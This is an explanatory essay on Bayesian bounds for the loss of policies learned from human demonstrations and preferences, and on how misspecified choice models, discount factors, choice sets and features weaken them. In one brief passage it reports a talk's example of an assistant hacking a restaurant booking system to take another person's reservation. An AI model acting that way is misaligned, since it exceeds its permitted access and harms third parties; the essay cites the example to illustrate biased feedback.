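Credible bounds do have correct coverage in one sense. Suppose that a person's reward function R really is a random draw from the prior, and that their behaviour D then follows the assumed model of choice. Let L(D) be the limit that contains a share α of the posterior for each possible D, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the loss is within the limit and 0 if it isn't. Then

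Pr(loss ≤ L(D)) = Σ_R Σ_D P(R) P(D | R) × 1[loss(π, R) ≤ L(D)]

= Σ_D P(D) × Σ_R P(R | D) × 1[loss(π, R) ≤ L(D)]

= Σ_D P(D) × α = α

The second line uses Bayes' rule, P(R) P(D | R) = P(D) P(R | D), and the third uses the definition of L(D). For continuous quantities, integrals replace the sums. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach* (Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues, 2004) proves the same result for physicists who count particle events.

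The first line of the proof assumes that people are distributed according to the prior and behave as the model of choice describes. If either assumption is wrong, the result no longer follows. The result is also an average over people, so a figure of 95% can hide large differences between them.

Suppose that customers in the delivery example differ in the weight w they put on safety, and that w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which the system uses as its prior. The system gets one noisy reading of each customer's w, with a normally distributed error that also has standard deviation 1. Because the system favours fast routes, a customer's loss grows with w, so an upper limit on w gives an upper limit on the loss. The 95% upper credible limit on w is half the reading plus 1.16. For a customer with weight w, this limit holds with the probability that a standard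 normal variable is below 2.33 − w.

| Customer | How often the 95% limit holds |
|---|---|
| Average (w = 0) | 99% |
| One standard deviation more cautious | 91% |
| Two standard deviations more cautious | 63% |
| Three standard deviations more cautious | 25% |

Averaged over all customers, the limit holds exactly 95% of the time. Even though every assumption is true, the failures mainly affect the most cautious people, who lose the most from fast routes. The prior pulls each customer's estimate towards the average, which makes it more accurate for typical customers but less accurate for unusual ones. The company can truthfully advertise a 95% guarantee for its customers as a group, but an individual customer can't conclude that the limit would hold for them in 95% of repetitions. Heinrich and colleagues note that in some problems a 95% credible interval has zero coverage for certain true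 values.

In other problems, credible bounds have good coverage for every true value. For the simplest case of counting events, Heinrich and colleagues prove that the coverage of their 90% credible limits never falls below 90%. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) checks coverage by simulating 1,000 data sets, each with a different true value, and finds that about 5% of the 95% intervals miss. To see whether particular true values caused the misses, the paper takes 20 of the values that had led to a miss and generates 1,000 new data sets for each. The intervals missed between 37 and 54 times per thousand, so the original misses were due to chance.

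More data can also bring the two kinds of bound closer together. In the delivery example, taking 100 readings instead of one raises coverage for a customer two standard deviations from the average from 63% to 93%. The general result is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under technical conditions and with a correctly specified model, the prior's influence vanishes as data accumulate, and credible intervals come to coincide with confidence intervals. A single demonstration is far from that limit. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position*, add that the theorem has little application in modern machine learning, where a model often has at least as many parameters as data points.

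### The grid-world results

Brown and Niekum tested their limits in simulated worlds where they knew the true reward function. They generated 200 grids of 9 by 9 cells, with one of eight features active in each cell, and drew the true feature weights at random. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They computed the best policy for each grid and used it to produce demonstrations 100 steps long. An existing learning algorithm produced a policy from the demonstrations, and they compared limits on its loss. All the limits in the table below have a stated confidence of 95%.

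| Limit | After 1 demonstration | After 5 | After 9 | How often the limit held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 0.95-value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| Posterior, 0.99-value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Hoeffding-style bound | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The last row comes from a 2008 result by Syed and Schapire, which limits how far the average feature counts in the demonstrations can differ from their expected values. No policy can lose more than 10 in these worlds, so all three figures in the row would be true of any policy. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. It would take about 200 demonstrations to bring it below 10, and 23,146 to match the 0.94 that the posterior gave after one. In a similar comparison that Trinh and colleagues later made on their own scale, the Hoeffding-style bound needed 146,166 demonstrations to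 guarantee a loss half as large as a random policy's, and about 3.65 million to guarantee a tenth.

The posterior method needs so few demonstrations because it assumes more. Its model of how the demonstrator chooses actions makes every action evidence about the reward. Brown and Niekum set c to 100, so if a demonstrator detours around some kind of cell, reward functions that make the detour clearly wasteful become very improbable. The prior then spreads probability evenly over the weights that remain plausible, so a few extreme reward functions can't determine the limit. The Hoeffding-style bound uses neither assumption. It depends only on how often the demonstrator met each feature, and it must hold for any weights. It is also a confidence bound, while the posterior limit is a credible bound, so the two figures of 95% do not mean the same thing. Part of the gap between one demonstration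 and 23,146 arises because the Hoeffding-style guarantee must hold for every possible demonstrator with the assumed features.

The 98% in the table comes from a simulation in which the true weights were drawn from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior. The demonstrator always took a best action, which is close to what c = 100 assumes. These conditions were close to those of the average-coverage proof, under which coverage would average about 96%. They did not match exactly, partly because Brown and Niekum removed repeated state–action pairs, which could otherwise distort the likelihood. The result is good evidence that the algorithm and its code work as intended, but it could hardly have revealed a fault in the model of intent, because the simulated demonstrators were built to fit that model. When Brown and Niekum made the demonstrator act at random a fifth of the time, the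 accuracy came to depend on the choice of c.

The 98% is also an average over reward functions, so it doesn't show how reliable the limit is for any particular one. To find out, researchers would have to fix a reward function and generate many sets of demonstrations from it. When a demonstrator always takes the best action, its demonstrations differ mainly because of chance slips and different starting cells, so if the limit fails once for some reward function, it may fail for that function most of the time.

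In the highway test, Brown and Niekum did not assume a true reward function, so they had no true loss to compare with the limits. They checked only whether the posterior limits ranked the three policies correctly, and the limits did. A ranking can be correct even when every limit is too low, so this result supports using the method to choose between policies but does not test the 95%.

Trinh and colleagues tested the method with 11 people, who taught simulated agents in a grid world and a driving task using reward functions they designed themselves or received at random. About 14% of their grid-world demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were not optimal. They rated the resulting policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 to 4.0 for two simpler rules for deciding when to stop, but the differences were not statistically significant. The ratings suggest the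 method can work with imperfect teachers. With so few participants, the study could not have distinguished a 95% limit from an 85% one.

### The case for conditioning on a model

A Bayesian statistician can accept all of this and still defend the posterior percentage. A customer who has made one set of choices would rather know how likely a large loss is given those choices than see a frequency over choices they might have made but didn't. Answering that requires a prior and a model of choice. Haußmann and colleagues write that, given both, Bayes' rule is the only coherent way to update on the data, assuming that the distributions are well specified. From this point of view, probabilities are always conditional on a model, and a strength of the method is that the model is explicit. Anyone who disagrees with the prior or with c can change it and recompute the limit.

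A bound can also have correct coverage without being sensible. Heinrich and colleagues describe frequentist procedures that sometimes return an empty interval, or one that contains every physically possible value, and still have exactly the coverage they claim. The limit of 142.59 in the grid world is likewise valid at 95% confidence but rules out nothing.

If the model is right, a posterior probability has two advantages over an ordinary fixed-sample safety test. First, a robot can recompute its limit after every demonstration and stop as soon as the limit is low enough, because the posterior depends on the demonstrations and not on the reason for stopping. Second, requiring a posterior probability of at least 95% for every pass ensures that at least 95% of the policies that pass meet the limit, on average over the prior, which a Seldonian guarantee of 95% does not.

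Melev and Kauermann deny that a posterior justifies a statement of uncertainty. They accept that Bayesian methods update beliefs validly, but credit frequentist methods with valid behaviour in the long run. They would treat a posterior only as a way of weighting a collection of models, so "95%" would mean that 95% of the weight lies in some region, for a collection built with a given prior. They propose to judge a prior by how often its 95% prediction intervals contain the true outcome, either on average over data sets or in the worst case. They concede that frequentist methods, too, are valid only if the class of models is correct.

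The meaning of the 95% depends on whether the prior describes anyone's knowledge. If a delivery company had surveyed its customers, it could use the results as a prior, and the 95% would be a forecast about real people. Brown and Niekum's uniform prior does not come from such a survey, and what it assumes depends on the units of the features. If developers measure crash risk per thousand trips instead of per million, a uniform prior over the weights implies a different assumption about how much people care about crashes. With such a prior, the coverage proof averages over a population that may not resemble any group of users.

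The model of how people choose is harder to defend as a matter of opinion, because its predictions about behaviour can be false. If people choose differently, the Bayesian's probability is conditional on a false premise, and a confidence bound derived from the same likelihood can also fall short of its stated coverage.

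## What happens to the bound if people do not choose as the model assumes?

In the delivery example, the customer took the safer route on 76 of 100 trips. Under the Boltzmann formula, that rate fixes the product of the consistency parameter β and the reward difference Δ between the routes:

β Δ = ln(0.76 / 0.24) ≈ 1.15

Developers cannot tell from the trips how this product divides into its two factors. Those who assume β = 1 will infer that the safer route is worth 1.15 more to the customer per trip, while those who assume β = 5 will infer 0.23. Suppose the system always takes the faster route and so loses Δ on every trip. The last column below gives a 95% credible limit on its loss over 100 trips, using a uniform prior on Δ and a normal approximation to the posterior.

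| Assumed β | Inferred Δ | 95% limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 154 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 77 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 31 |

If the customer's real consistency is β = 1, the real loss is about 115. Developers who assumed β = 5 would report a limit of 31 with the same 95% confidence. Data from more trips would tighten all three limits, but the developers still couldn't tell which row is right.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that, for behaviour of this kind, misjudging how consistently people choose is equivalent to rescaling the reward, as long as the method allows the rescaled reward. Brown and Niekum's method does not, because it requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to one, so a wrong β distorts the trade-off between the features.

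Suppose the safer route avoids one unit of risk and takes one more unit of time, so that Δ is the weight on safety minus the weight on time. The customer's choices then imply a weight on safety of 0.79 if β = 2 and 0.62 if β = 5. On a new journey where the safer route takes two more units of time, the safer route scores higher if β = 2 and the faster one scores higher if β = 5. The developers could tell which value is right by watching the customer on journeys of the new kind, where the customer would choose the safer route 67% of the time if β = 2 and 32% of the time if β = 5. This test works only if the customer is equally consistent on both kinds of journey.

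### A wrong setting can make the guarantee look better

Brown and Niekum tested the effect in their grid worlds, using the demonstrator that acted at random a fifth of the time. With c (their β) above 1 and up to 10, the limits were highly accurate and still tighter than the limit from feature counts alone. With c = 50, they were even tighter but often fell below the true loss.

When c is high, slips count as strong evidence about the reward function. Suppose there are only two actions, and one has an expected return 0.1 lower than the other. If the demonstrator takes the worse one by accident, the slip raises the odds of a reward function with the opposite preference, relative to the true one, by a factor of 1.6 at c = 5 and 148 at c = 50. In a demonstration of 100 steps where one action in four is best, about 15 steps will be slips of this kind. At c = 50, the posterior concentrates on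 reward functions under which the slips would be deliberate choices. Few reward functions meet that condition, so the spread of losses is narrow.

No value of c describes this demonstrator correctly, because Boltzmann-rational people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random slips are equally likely however serious they are. The bounds nevertheless held over a wide range of c, which suggests that a cautious value can compensate for some error in the form of the model. That value is hard to choose. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, and Brown and Niekum left tuning c for a particular person and task to future work.

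They could see the failure at c = 50 only because they knew the true reward. A team without that knowledge would see that the limit on the loss was lower and might prefer that setting. The fitting procedure would not reveal the problem either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not follow the assumed model, the model still implies a well-defined reward, but it need not be the person's own.

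### Which departures a method can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly how a person may differ from each standard model before the inference goes wrong, even with unlimited data. It uses two definitions of success. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one also requires it to rank every pair of policies in the same order.

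| Assumed model of choice | Departures that keep the best policies right | Departures that keep the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

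The third model describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

The Boltzmann model does well in the middle column. For example, someone who slips at random 20% of the time still takes the best action most often. But identifying the best policy is not enough to bound the loss of an arbitrary policy, because that loss depends on how much worse the other policies are. Even the correct ranking in the right-hand column is not enough, since a wrong β preserves the ranking but changed the limit fivefold in the route example.

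The 2023 paper also showed that an error in the discount factor, or in the researcher's model of how actions lead to outcomes, removes the guarantee that the best policies are right. Skalse and Abate presumed then that a small error would leave the inferred reward roughly correct, but they withdrew that view a year later in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They measured the distance between reward functions from 0, where two functions rank all policies alike, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They found that if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, no method of the usual kind can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and at 0.5 two functions are nearly unrelated.

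The cause is a type of reward that has no effect on behaviour. Give each situation s an arbitrary value Φ(s), and on every step from s to s′ add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the person's discount factor. Over a whole journey, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting point, so no policy gains on any other. If the researcher uses a different discount factor γ′, the terms no longer cancel completely, and each journey's return keeps an extra amount:

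(γ − γ′) × (Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + γ′²Φ(s₃) + …)

The first factor may be tiny, but Φ can be as large as we like, so the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. Researchers seldom know a person's discount factor precisely. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates vary widely, and that behavioural scientists have found that people discount hyperbolically, so no single γ fits them.

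The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous model of choice, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees a small error in the inferred reward when behaviour differs slightly from what the model predicts. For example, someone who barely cares which action they take will act almost at random, and so will someone with exactly the opposite faint preferences. A slight change in behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred reward. In this example the person loses little from the mistake, because their preferences are faint, so the theorem is less worrying for a bound on loss than for a method meant to learn what people value.

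These results are all worst cases over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the family of reward functions can remove them. For instance, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one transition ever earns a reward. The highway reward, with six weights on lanes and collisions, leaves much less room for arbitrary Φ terms than an unrestricted reward does. The restriction helps only if the person's true reward belongs to the restricted family.

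### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) starts from a similarly bad case and then looks for conditions that exclude it. In the example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low numbers (θ near 0) or high ones (θ near 1). The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is very close to 0 they greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers around 1. This range can be so narrow that their behaviour as a whole almost matches the model. But if the one recorded choice falls within it, the researcher infers that θ is near 1.

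They prove that such a person exists for any data set in any problem with continuous actions, however closely the model must match the person. The quirks have to sit at exactly the actions that the researcher happened to record, and Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. Under two further conditions, they prove that

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) × average KL divergence of the model from the person

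where θ* is the true set of reward parameters and θ̂ the inferred set. The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average on the right covers the situations that the person actually visits.

One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, to curve downwards by at least κ everywhere. With plentiful data, the true parameters fit the data worse than the best-fitting ones by at most the divergence on the right. The fit worsens by at least κ/2 times the squared distance from the best-fitting parameters, so the true parameters must lie close to them.

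For comparisons between two options with a linear reward, the assumed model meets the second condition if the weights have fixed limits and the comparisons vary every feature. The constant κ can be very small, though. In the route example with β = 1, the curvature is the probability of taking the safer route times the probability of taking the faster one, which is 0.18 for someone who takes the safer route 76% of the time and 0.01 for someone who takes it 99% of the time. The condition is harder to meet with demonstrations, because a change in the reward can change the best plan. Hong and colleagues give an example of a small grid where moving up from the centre is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, which violates the condition.

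A linear bound can also be loose. For a person with mistaken beliefs about what their actions do, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the mistake times a multiplier that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. In their grid worlds, which have five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier is 75,000, so the bound allows a huge divergence even for a mistake of 1%.

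In their experiments, however, the researchers saw no sign that a small flaw in the assumed model caused a large error in the inferred reward. They recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players generally misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching pads off to the side. As the researchers moved their assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, the error in the inferred reward shrank. But the only unknown was the position of the pad, a single number, so the experiment could hardly have produced the ambiguities that Skalse and Abate describe.

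Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting reward functions, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but does not affect any decision. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs have similar parameters, yet switching from one to the other reverses every preference. The first objection applies to learning from demonstrations in general. The second is weaker for methods that fix the scale of the weights, such as Brown and Niekum's. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of choice can cause large errors in the reward and that better models reduce them. The latter finding agrees with Hong and colleagues' more hopeful results.

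Neither side's theorems prove that a 95% limit keeps its coverage. The limit can be wrong even when the reward is nearly right. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, an error of 0.05 in each weight can change a policy's loss by as much as 1, which is more than the limit of 0.94 they reported after one demonstration.

### Options the person did not have

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen action with the person's alternatives, so a mistake about those alternatives can lead to a wrong inference even when people choose exactly as the formula describes. Suppose the faster road was closed on 30 of the customer's 100 trips and the developers didn't know it. On the 70 trips with a real choice, the customer took the safer route 46 times, so βΔ is 0.65 instead of 1.15. If the road was closed on 60 trips, the customer took the faster route on 24 of the other 40, and the system has inferred the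 reverse of what they want.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The researchers simulated such errors in four grid worlds with lava to avoid. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one randomly drawn set, and a robot interpreted that demonstration as a choice from another. Regret in the table is how much lower the robot's return was than that of a robot that knew the person's real options.

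| Which set contains the best demonstration | How the robot's assumed set differs from the person's | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Too small | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Both | Too large | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Both | Each has options the other lacks | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Only the robot's | Too large | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| Only the robot's | Each has options the other lacks | Varied | 2.06 |

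The median regret was zero in every row, so most of these errors did no damage. The mean in the last row is high because of rare cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. These occur when the person's best available option is the worst in the set the robot assumes the person chose from. In one case, the person had only poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained shorter routes with even less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long journeys and lava.

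Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This tends to leave the robot underconfident, which would usually loosen a bound. The advice is sensible but doesn't protect against every error, because the shopper's robot went wrong by assuming one packet too many.

The formula is also sensitive to how people treat near-duplicate options. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from axioms, the most important being that adding an irrelevant option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. The paper calls its version of this axiom a strong assumption and considers it appropriate when the actions are independent of one another. Suppose a second safe road opens beside the first, and the customer now takes each safe road on 38 trips and the faster road on 24, as before. The formula gives βΔ = ln(38/24) = 0.46, so the customer's preference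 for safety appears to have fallen by 60% when it has not changed.

### How well the formulas fit people

Comparisons between two answers avoid much of this trouble because the annotator sees both options. However, several recent studies have found that annotators often don't choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes.

The formula requires the odds of preference to multiply. If people prefer A to B at odds of 4 to 1, and B to C at 4 to 1, they must prefer A to C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) developed tests for violations of this kind of rule and found substantial cycles in real data that earlier analyses had missed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

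Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the version of the model whose predictions are closest, in KL divergence, to people's real preference rates. This measure of closeness weights each pair of options by how often annotators compared it. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If they never compare A with C, the model predicts that 94% of people prefer A to C, although 80% prefer C. The learned reward, and any bound computed from it, therefore depends on which comparisons the researchers asked for.

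In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether some answers express preferences at all. They studied two data sets of human feedback on language models. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were just random noise around a shared opinion, removing these annotators should have left the averages roughly unchanged. However, part of the shift may have occurred because the inconsistent annotators also hold different views from the rest.

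They think the standard model works reasonably well when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and face a clear difference in quality. They also accept that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can express a real but weak preference. But they object that the same 75% could come from people who have no view, or whose answers depend on the wording or the order of the options, and that the formula treats all these cases alike.

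The choice model also treats a divided group like one undecided person. Suppose two people share the delivery account, and one chooses the safer route on all 76 of their trips while the other chooses the faster route on all 24 of theirs. The fitted model describes a single customer with a mild preference for safety. It assigns no loss to a policy that always takes the safer route, even though that policy gives the second person the wrong route every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal such a mixture of people, but rankings of three or more options can.

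*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested how firmly annotators hold the preferences they report. When the researchers swapped annotators' stated preferences for the opposite ones, the annotators did not notice. Reward models trained on similarly unstable labels showed no visible change in the standard evaluation metrics.

### Changing the model or the way people answer

One response is to use a better model of choice. Many methods assume that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the rewards collected in it, while others assume that they judge it by regret, meaning how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best possible ones. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports earlier findings that the regret model fits human preferences better and leads to rewards that match people's aims more closely. The paper itself instead uses training and redesigned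 interfaces to bring people's answers closer to whichever model the researchers have chosen. This could make a bound more accurate for the people who gave the data, provided that the training changes only how they express their preferences.

People who are still learning a task need a different model, because their early choices reflect mistaken beliefs about the options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the Boltzmann formula does not model learning, and adds the assumption that the person's reward estimates approach the true values over time.

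*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β instead of holding it constant. β is lowered for comparisons where a cognitive bias is likely to have affected the answer, so that those comparisons count for less. This reduces the damage from a suspect answer but can't recover what the person would have said without the bias.

Keeping a whole posterior over rewards does not solve the problem either. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recommended that systems stay uncertain about the reward, because this protects them against accidental correlations in the data. But she added that systematically biased feedback will still lead to badly wrong conclusions. In one of the talk's examples, a user approves of an assistant for getting a table at a full restaurant, unaware that it hacked the booking system and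 replaced someone else's reservation. Taking that approval at face value raises the posterior probability that the user wants this behavior.

Researchers have also tried to learn the model of choice from the same behaviour as the reward. Skalse and Abate describe Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that learning both this way always admits degenerate solutions if the method favours the simplest joint explanation. In the route example, the customer's 76% fits β = −1 and Δ = −1.15 as well as it fits β = 1 and Δ = 1.15. The negative values describe someone who prefers the faster route but usually picks the option they like less. No number of trips can rule this out, so the developers have to assume that people tend to choose what they want.

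## What happens if the features leave out something people care about?

Even with a correct model of choice, developers can only learn how much a person cares about the features on their list. Suppose the list in the delivery example contains travel time and crash risk, but the customer also dislikes having vans drive past a school. The true reward then has an extra term:

R*(s) = w·φ(s) + u ψ(s)

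Here w·φ(s) is the weighted sum of the listed features, ψ(s) measures the omitted property and u is its weight. Write Φ(π) for the expected total of the listed features over a journey under policy π, and Ψ(π) for the expected total of ψ. If b is the best policy under R*, the true loss is

loss(π, R*) = w·[Φ(b) − Φ(π)] + u[Ψ(b) − Ψ(π)]

Every reward function in the posterior has the form w′·φ(s), so no sampled loss contains the second term. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.999% only means picking a higher loss from the same list. Leaving a feature out is equivalent to including it with a prior that assigns probability 1 to a weight of zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of data can change that probability.

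Suppose two routes take the same time and have the same crash risk, but one passes the school, and the customer would give up 0.75 units of reward per trip to avoid it. Over 100 trips, a policy that always passes the school loses 75 more units of reward than one that never does. The two policies have the same Φ, so they get the same limit at every confidence level. Even if the customer avoided the school on 95 trips out of 100, the model would still give each choice a probability of one half under every w′, so the posterior would not change.

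If the omitted property is correlated with a listed one, the data shift the posterior in a misleading way. Developers who assumed β = 1 inferred from the customer's 76 safer trips that the safer route was worth 1.15 more per trip. Suppose 0.75 of that came from avoiding the school on the faster route, leaving 0.40 for the differences in time and crash risk. On a new journey with the same times and crash risks but the school on the safer route, the faster route is better for the customer by 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 per trip. A policy that always takes the safer route therefore loses 35 over 100 trips. The calculated limit on its loss is still zero, even at 99.999% confidence, because almost all of the posterior favours the safer route.

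A listed feature has the opposite effect when the data contain little information about it. Its weight can take many values in the posterior, which spreads out the losses and raises the limit. Developers who are unsure whether a property matters are therefore safer including it, although each extra feature tends to make the limit looser.

### Features that a network learns

Lists written by hand are short, and nobody can write one for raw video. Brown and colleagues had a neural network learn the features instead. Their method, Bayesian REX (for Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), started from 12 mediocre recordings of an Atari game, ranked by score, which made 66 pairs. They hid the score and the remaining lives on the screen. The method then had four steps:

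1. Train a network to compress four successive screen images into 64 numbers. These numbers had to be good enough for five tasks: working out which action the player took between two moments, predicting what comes next, judging how far apart in time two moments are, reconstructing the image, and telling which of two recordings ranked higher.
2. Freeze the network and treat the 64 numbers as the features φ(s).
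3. Sample the 64 weights w from their posterior, given the rankings.
4. Play 100 games with the policy under assessment, average its feature totals to get Φ(π), multiply by each sampled w, and report the return that lies 5% of the way up.

Freezing the features makes the method fast. The program adds up the features of each recording once, and after that, testing each new candidate w takes only a few multiplications. If every layer could change, the program would have to run all the recordings through the network again for each candidate.

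The drawback is that the posterior covers only the last layer of the network. Steps 2 to 4 treat the features as known, although another round of training might have produced different ones. Brown and colleagues' tests show how much the features can matter. They trained features in three ways on the same Beam Rider recordings, then trained game-playing policies on the resulting rewards. Without the ranking task, the policies scored 144 and 180 points. With only the ranking task they scored about 3,800 and 4,300, and with all five tasks about 5,500 and 5,900. Each version had its own posterior over weights, and none of these posteriors allowed for the possibility that the features were poor.

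In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) tested an earlier version whose features came from the ranking task alone. In Beam Rider, this version gave a lower bound of 61.2 to a policy that scored 879 and 9.6 to one that scored 2,619. The first policy had been trained on the learned reward, which creates a further problem, but the researchers also suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings. The other four tasks were meant to prevent this overfitting.

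Learned features are also hard to inspect for gaps. When Brown and colleagues reconstructed Space Invaders screens from 64 learned features, the player's ship seemed to be missing. They thought the information was probably still in the features and that the reconstruction had failed to use it. They stated that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, and left detecting missing features to future work.

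### The do-nothing policy

The 2020 tests compared four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score, and a fifth that does nothing. In some games the idle policy survives until the emulator times out after about 100,000 steps, so a learned reward that gives a little for every step can add up to a high return.

In Beam Rider, the do-nothing policy scored no points and policy D scored 2,587, but the do-nothing policy had the higher average return under the posterior, 102.5 compared with 57.6. Anyone who looked only at the average would have picked it. The problem was visible in its 95% lower bound, which was −1,557.1, far below the 7.9 of the weakest trained policy. Some sampled reward functions rated idling as slightly good and others as slightly bad, and those small differences added up over the long game.

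The results for Breakout were less reassuring. The researchers trained the last policy in the table on the most probable reward function in the posterior.

| Policy | True score | Lower bound, 12 recordings | Lower bound, 14 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

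With the original 12 recordings, the do-nothing policy ranked above policy A, and the best policy came last. Brown and colleagues suggest that the best policy came last because the highest-scoring recording earned only 32 points and none reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings were consistent with the idea that a player should hit only the lower ones. The researchers then added one recording of the best policy, ranked above all the others, and one of the do-nothing policy, ranked below them. The bounds from the new posterior ranked all six policies correctly.

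None of these bounds is measured in points. The method fixes the length of the weight vector at 1, but the scale of the features depends on how the network was trained. As Brown and Niekum noted in 2019, the scale of the true reward is unknown, so the results are most useful for comparing policies. A user can't say in advance what bound would be good enough. With a required minimum of 10, for instance, a user would have rejected policy D before the two extra recordings and accepted it afterwards, although D played the same way.

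### How far a 95% bound should move

A 95% credible bound is supposed to change when the data do, though a move from −370.2 to 289.1 after adding two recordings may seem large. The change is somewhat less extreme than it sounds, because ranking the two against the other 12 and each other adds 25 comparisons to the original 66. The first bound meant that the rankings left a 5% probability of a return below −370.2, while the average return under the posterior was 98.2. On this view, the bound was useful because a gap that wide is a reason to ask someone about the policy, and in this case one ranked recording settled the matter.

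This reply works for the best policy in Breakout but less well for the do-nothing policy, whose bound gave no special reason for concern. In a third game, Seaquest, the do-nothing policy scored zero and had a bound of 842.5, while policy D scored 888 and had a bound of 25.3. The researchers knew to check the do-nothing policy because they had included it as a likely way to exploit the learned reward, and they could see its true score. After they added one ranked recording of it, its average return under the posterior and its bound were −321.7 and −578.2.

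Such reversals should be rare if the model is right. A posterior probability equals the average of the probabilities that new data could lead to, so an outcome with a probability of 5% can become more likely than not in at most one case in ten. Yet in Seaquest the do-nothing policy's estimated return went from almost certainly above 842.5 to well below zero, and in Breakout it went from almost certainly above 1.0 to an average of −5.0. Two reversals in tests on five games are a reason to doubt the original 95%, though they do not prove the model wrong.

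The extra recordings helped in both games because the frozen features already distinguished idling from playing, so the researchers only had to correct the weights. If idling and playing had produced the same features, no ranking could have separated the two policies, and the sampled reward functions would not have disagreed about which was better. A wide spread can therefore alert researchers only to differences that the features record.

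### Uncertainty about the features themselves

One way to include some uncertainty about the features is to train several complete networks and see where they disagree. Brown and colleagues tried this with five networks, each started from different random settings and trained on different extracts of the recordings. In all five games, the do-nothing policy's bound was below those of policies A to D, including in Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had been badly wrong. But in three of the games, the ensemble ranked D, the best of the four, below A. The networks were also trained without the four extra tasks, so the comparison with Bayesian REX doesn't isolate the effect of letting the features vary.

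More recent work on neural networks in general is divided. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from separately trained whole networks. Training several last layers on one shared network takes less computation, but *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that these layers tend to converge on the same function, so their disagreement can disappear.

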